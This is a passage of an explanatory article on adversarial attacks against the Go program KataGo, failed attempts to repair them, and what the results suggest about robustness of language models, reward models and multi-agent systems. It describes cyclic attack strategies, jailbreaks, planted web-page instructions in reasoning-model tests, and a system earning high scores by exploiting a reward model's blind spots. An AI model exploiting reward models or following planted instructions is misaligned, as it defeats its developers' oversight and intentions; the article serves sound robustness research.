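Training on selected positions had stopped each attack that KataGo practised against. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried repeating the cycle of attack and retraining, hoping that eventually there would be no attacks left to find, as the team behind the robot experiments had proposed. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. This gave it far more practice against attacks than KataGo's main training run did, and nobody had to pick positions by hand.

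At 256 visits, each victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games, and it kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But few victims reached 100%, even though the adversaries played badly by normal standards. The repeated training also appears to have made the final victim somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, since the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

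The researchers trained three adversaries against that final victim. One was the ninth in the series. The other two had never played against the intermediate victims, so they were a better test of how the defence would hold up against an attacker from outside the series.

| Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
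| New, from the early version | 512 | 81% |
| New, from the early version | 4,096 | 4% |
| New, from the original cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% |
| New, from the original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 5% |

All three used cyclic attacks. The adversary trained from the early version leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and gets the victim to link parts of its ring with "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent moves into one half of the gap, the player can connect through the other. At the end, the adversary threatens to split one of these joints. The victim fills the gap to stay connected, and the adversary captures the entire ring on the next move. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's exposed stones instead.

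The two new adversaries did poorly at 4,096 visits, so repeated training may have made deep traps harder to find. The training didn't remove them all, since the ninth adversary won 59% of its games at the same depth. More training might have helped the new adversaries too, but that is hard to predict, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

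The attacks in the series differed mainly in the stones inside the ring. One adversary built a very large group there, later ones used smaller groups or ko fights (repeated captures around a single point), and the ninth settled on a small diamond. A human player could beat them all the same way, by capturing the inside group in time, but the victim had to learn each variation almost separately.

### Replacing the convolutional network

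If passing information between neighbours causes the error, a network that passes information differently might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can draw information directly from any other. They trained this network from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU days. FAR AI judged it to be just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

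An adversary trained against the transformer beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

Counting its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, which is also a weaker player than KataGo. But the experiment was meant to test whether a network without convolutions would still make the mistake, and it showed that such a network can.

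The result is evidence against the part of Wu's hypothesis that blames convolution. It doesn't prove that KataGo counts liberties in some other way, because a transformer could learn an equally faulty method. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The result doesn't contradict his other point, that self-play contains too few rings. The transformer learned from self-play too, so its training did just as little to correct a method that almost always works. Tseng and colleagues likewise name self-play as a likely remaining cause, though they don't rule out a weakness of deep learning in general.

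The variety of ring positions, as well as their rarity, helps explain why KataGo kept failing after Wu had added rings to its training. In a 2024 reply to a reader who wondered whether the attacks had different causes, Wu described how much these positions vary. The ring can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be in a race to capture a group outside it, and every group can have a different number of liberties. Ko fights and rings within rings add more cases. The number of distinct situations grows exponentially as these features combine.

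Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them, and what the network learns from them apparently doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Wu thinks an adversary finds one or two of the many remaining errors more or less by chance, and its training then doesn't push it to find others. That fits the nine rounds, in which fixing one weakness repeatedly led to another cyclic attack.

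### What the repairs achieved, and KataGo since 2024

Training the victims to stop known attacks took 282 GPU days over the nine rounds, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The repairs also seem to have left attackers with fewer options. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that other shapes no longer worked reliably.

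New attacks took more compute to train, at least against deep search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU days, including all its earlier training, and won 75% at the same depth. But KataGo's own training had also grown, so the attacker's compute as a share of the victim's barely changed, from 10% to 9% by Tseng and colleagues' estimates. The repairs helped less when KataGo searched less. Against the victim of the nine rounds, a new adversary needed only about 500 GPU days to win over 60% of games at 256 visits, and it reached that level sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat unrepaired KataGo.

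In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliable in every variation.

Another network from 2024 alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. It plays better than comparable convolutional networks, and it cut an adversary's success rate from about 70% to 24%. Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable to ring positions from the original attack. Since those positions came from an existing adversary, the test doesn't show how well the hybrid would do against one trained to beat it.

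KataGo itself has since moved to transformers, and the strongest network in its public training run is now one. According to the run's update log, the first official release to support transformers came out on July 29, 2026, and the run began using them for self-play in late August. The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that the new design alone will remove the weakness, though these networks are much stronger than the one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026 against a newly trained adversary. The most recent network with a known result is the one from May 2024, which lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

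## What the Go results say about other highly capable systems (2023 to 2026)

KataGo normally beats the best professionals, but a strong amateur who knows the cyclic attack can beat it. Since 2023, people have disagreed about whether such a program counts as superhuman and whether other highly capable AI systems are likely to have similar weaknesses.

### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023) argued that no Go program should be called superhuman while strong human players could beat the best ones. The original title described Go as "un-solved", but the author changed it after commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody had done for Go.

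One commenter also doubted that people deserved the credit for beating KataGo, since an algorithm had found the strategy using 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too. If someone used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and won by exploiting it, we would still say they had beaten him. The commenter thought this was less clear if the computer had first played a simulated Carlsen millions of times. The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of games, so the computer would have to supply an idea simple enough to learn and apply in new positions, which is what chess players call a strategy.

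The author didn't expect Carlsen to have any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. This difference seems more important than who gets the credit. Normally only a player close to a champion's level can exploit the champion's weaknesses, but the adversary that beats KataGo loses to novices.

The same commenter had suggested that the problem was specific to KataGo, because the adversary rarely beat other programs. Wang replied that even a 3.5% win rate was far too high for such a weak player. Someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the top 250 players. The commenter withdrew the objection.

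Gleave told Scientific American that he has since adopted the phrase "typically superhuman" (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*, 2024). In the same article, Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A program's worst case is how it does against the opponent that is worst for it.

### Two ways to beat a Go program

Two events in 2026 illustrate the difference. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, starting each game with two handicap stones. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. According to the newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, and the two stones were worth about 17 points.

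Shin lost the first game badly. KataGo, running on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, played opening moves that upset his preparation and then took advantage of a small mistake at move 90, as 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points after avoiding fights and keeping the territory he had secured. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he used the cyclic attack.

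PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins in 2023. Shin needed a two-stone head start and generous time limits, and won by playing excellent Go. Pelrine, an amateur, beat a customised KataGo after giving it nine stones. Shin's match suggests that in ordinary play, at least at 20 seconds per move, KataGo may be less far above the best humans than many people assumed. Pelrine's wins show how badly it can do against someone who knows its weakness.

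In August 2026, Ke Jie, who lost all three games of a match against AlphaGo in 2017, described a method much closer to Pelrine's. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news post, reports that Ke said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by pretending to be stupid. He said researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found that they could do the same. The human plays chaotic, apparently senseless moves, and the program follows along and gradually loses, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favour. Ke stressed that the method exploits a bug and doesn't require great strength.

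The weak programs and the nine stones suggest that he was describing the cyclic attack. But the post includes no game records or program versions, so his remarks don't help much in judging whether KataGo's 2026 networks still lose this way. Ke also believed that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick, but he never got to try it.

### FAR AI's argument from Go

FAR AI's researchers think the Go results are a warning about AI in general. All three attempts at repair failed to stop new attacks, even though Go should be a favourable case for robustness, meaning the ability to perform well even when an opponent is trying to cause mistakes. The programs play far above human level, the rules allow only a few hundred moves each turn, and the game is adversarial, so ordinary training already rewards withstanding an opponent. These failures are a reason not to expect greater capability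 alone to make other systems robust.

Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Board* that more complicated real-world settings will probably be harder to defend than Go. Gleave likewise told Scientific American that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in Go, he saw little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in the near term. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a chatbot to provide harmful information despite its safety training.

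Gleave and colleagues also worry about using one AI system to supervise another. Developers often train a system to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network trained to rate its behaviour. If the reward model has blind spots, the system can earn a high score by exploiting them instead of doing what its developers want. This requires no human attacker, because training itself searches for whatever raises the score.

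The argument depends only on KataGo being superhuman in ordinary play. Shin's match does not refute that, since he had a handicap and much more time. The small number of legal moves may not make Go easy to defend, however. There are far too many possible positions to check, and Wu found that ring positions alone vary enormously. KataGo must also play for hundreds of moves, any of which can lose the game, whereas a chatbot can refuse a suspicious request or refer it to a person. On the other hand, winning at Go is exactly defined, while even experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

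Although Go is adversarial by nature, KataGo trained against copies of itself, which shared its blind spots and had no reason to play in the adversary's strange style. Wang mentioned that some researchers consider it "textbook level material" that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable policies. Language models learn from text by many people, so we may learn little about them from the blind spots that self-play produces. But self-play cannot fully explain such failures, because image classifiers trained on labelled photographs are also easy to fool.

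Self-play and network design may also worsen each other's effects. Another commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a network that could not recognise rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it would learn to guard against rings there. The attacker would then move to another corner, and the network would forget the first defence while learning the second. The nine rounds of retraining only partly supported this, because the networks kept their defences against earlier attacks.

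Another objection is that KataGo's network was frozen during the attack. A human who lost to the same trick several times would become suspicious, and a company can monitor its system and change it when something goes wrong. But language models also generally keep the same weights between updates, so an attacker can practise on a fixed version. One commenter welcomed the episode as a case of AI helping researchers find and remove a weakness, but new attacks succeeded even as KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training. Monitoring by people may be a better defence, but the experiments did not test it because nobody was monitoring KataGo.

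The gift attack exploited a weakness in KataGo unrelated to the cyclic attack, though deeper search usually corrected it. The cyclic attack might still depend on a peculiarity of one rare shape, but the probable cause of the ring error seems less peculiar than the error itself. If Wu is right, KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that was easier than the correct one and gave almost the same results in normal games, so its training rarely penalized the difference.

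The LessWrong post took this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Liberties are a simple, basic concept in Go, yet KataGo seems to have learned something slightly different. Any system that learns from examples could acquire a rule that works on nearly all of them and fails elsewhere. Weaknesses of this general kind would therefore be likely in other systems, but we can't infer from this how common they are or how easily an attacker could find them.

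Stephen Casper of MIT told Scientific American that the failed repairs were some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave reliably as intended. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was less sure what they meant for AI that far surpasses people. To him, the most important lesson was that "we do not fully understand the AI systems we build today". KataGo shows that superhuman skill does not guarantee robustness, but researchers have to test language models to find out whether those models become more robust as they improve.

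### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng, studied this at FAR AI. They used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the models classified text, for example by deciding whether an email was spam. The attacks added a short string of text to the input, and the researchers counted how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

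Without special training against attacks, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. When Pythia models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against the largest. But in spam detection, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models compared the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but they had received safety training, and the researchers think larger models learn more from it.

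The researchers then gave the classifiers adversarial training, repeatedly attacking them and adding the successful attacks to their training data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach the same robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. But no model of any size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Similarly, the repairs to KataGo stopped familiar rings better than new ones.

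Howe and colleagues also compared the compute needed for attack and defence. For a model of any given size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much compute as before, which favours the attacker. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and if the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. The study supports FAR AI's claim that capability alone is not enough, but it gives more reason for hope about combining greater size with adversarial training.

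Larger reward models are not always more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had learned from 26 million comparisons between answers and, as far as the researchers knew, had never had adversarial training. Attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often against the larger models, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust across the different attacks. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but FAR AI worries about this kind of supervising system.

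Greater model size also helps unevenly with ordinary, non-adversarial changes in wording. *FLUKE* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on school maths problems. Their unrobustness scores, where lower is better, were 10%, 2% and 2% for spelling changes and 22%, 17% and 18% for changes involving negation. Most of the improvement came from going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest model was still vulnerable to negation.

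### More computation before answering

A language model can also spend more computation on each answer by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this helps the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve maths problems and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker had written to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another, the attacker planted instructions on a web page that the models had to read.

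The researchers varied the attacker's effort and how much the models reasoned, without training the models against the attacks. In many cases, more reasoning brought the attacker's success rate close to zero. In some tests, though, attacks initially became more successful as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

More reasoning was a much less reliable defense against attempts to get help with harmful acts, because attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare a model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time to think but still has to deal with gaps in the law. Their experiments mostly used unambiguous rules, so the results don't show that reasoning can prevent misuse in general.

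Extra search also helped KataGo, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps a model more when the parts of an attacked input more closely resemble its training data. Adversarial training makes attacks more familiar, so models that are already robust should gain the most. In the paper's experiments on language models and images, less robust models also benefited from extra computation when the attack was weakened so that the input looked more familiar. KataGo's trouble with rings fits this idea, because rings were very rare in its training, but the experiments did not include Go.

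All these experiments used language models that are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so newer models may respond differently.

### Cooperative games and bystanders

The Go and robot experiments all used zero-sum games. In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so an adversary can hurt the victim by refusing to do its part. This attack always succeeds, so we learn nothing about the victim from it.

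Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), including Dennis from the original robot experiments, use a small game to explain the problem in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. In the version below, the victim chooses a row, its partner chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always chooses E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. This rules out E, which is never the best choice. Against a victim that always chooses A, the adversary can still choose D, which is a best response to a partner who chooses B. The victim can learn from this failure, because it could do better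 by sometimes choosing B. If it chooses A and B equally often, it gets an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

This requirement makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the most damaging attack on the victim also earns the adversary the most reward and is therefore already a best response.

Rational Policy Gradient puts the idea into practice by giving the adversary a separate training partner, called a "manipulator". The adversary learns only to cooperate with the manipulator and earn as much reward as possible, and never tries to harm the victim. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will affect the adversary's next learning steps, and adjusts that behaviour so that the adversary learns habits that will work badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the victim. In several cooperative games, the method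 found weaknesses in trained agents without sabotage, and variants of it produced agents that worked better with unfamiliar partners.

An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained apparently neutral bystanders in the combat game StarCraft II and in simulated driving. The bystanders earned reward when the victims suffered damage or took longer to finish. A bystander sees only part of what is happening, so a second network estimated this reward from the bystander's observations. The attacks reduced the victims' success rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft maps, by 80% in motorway driving and by 40% at an intersection.

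These results show that a bystander can do a lot of harm. Peng and colleagues did not require the bystanders to act rationally, so their experiments cannot show how much of that harm came from mistakes that better training could fix and how much no policy could have prevented.
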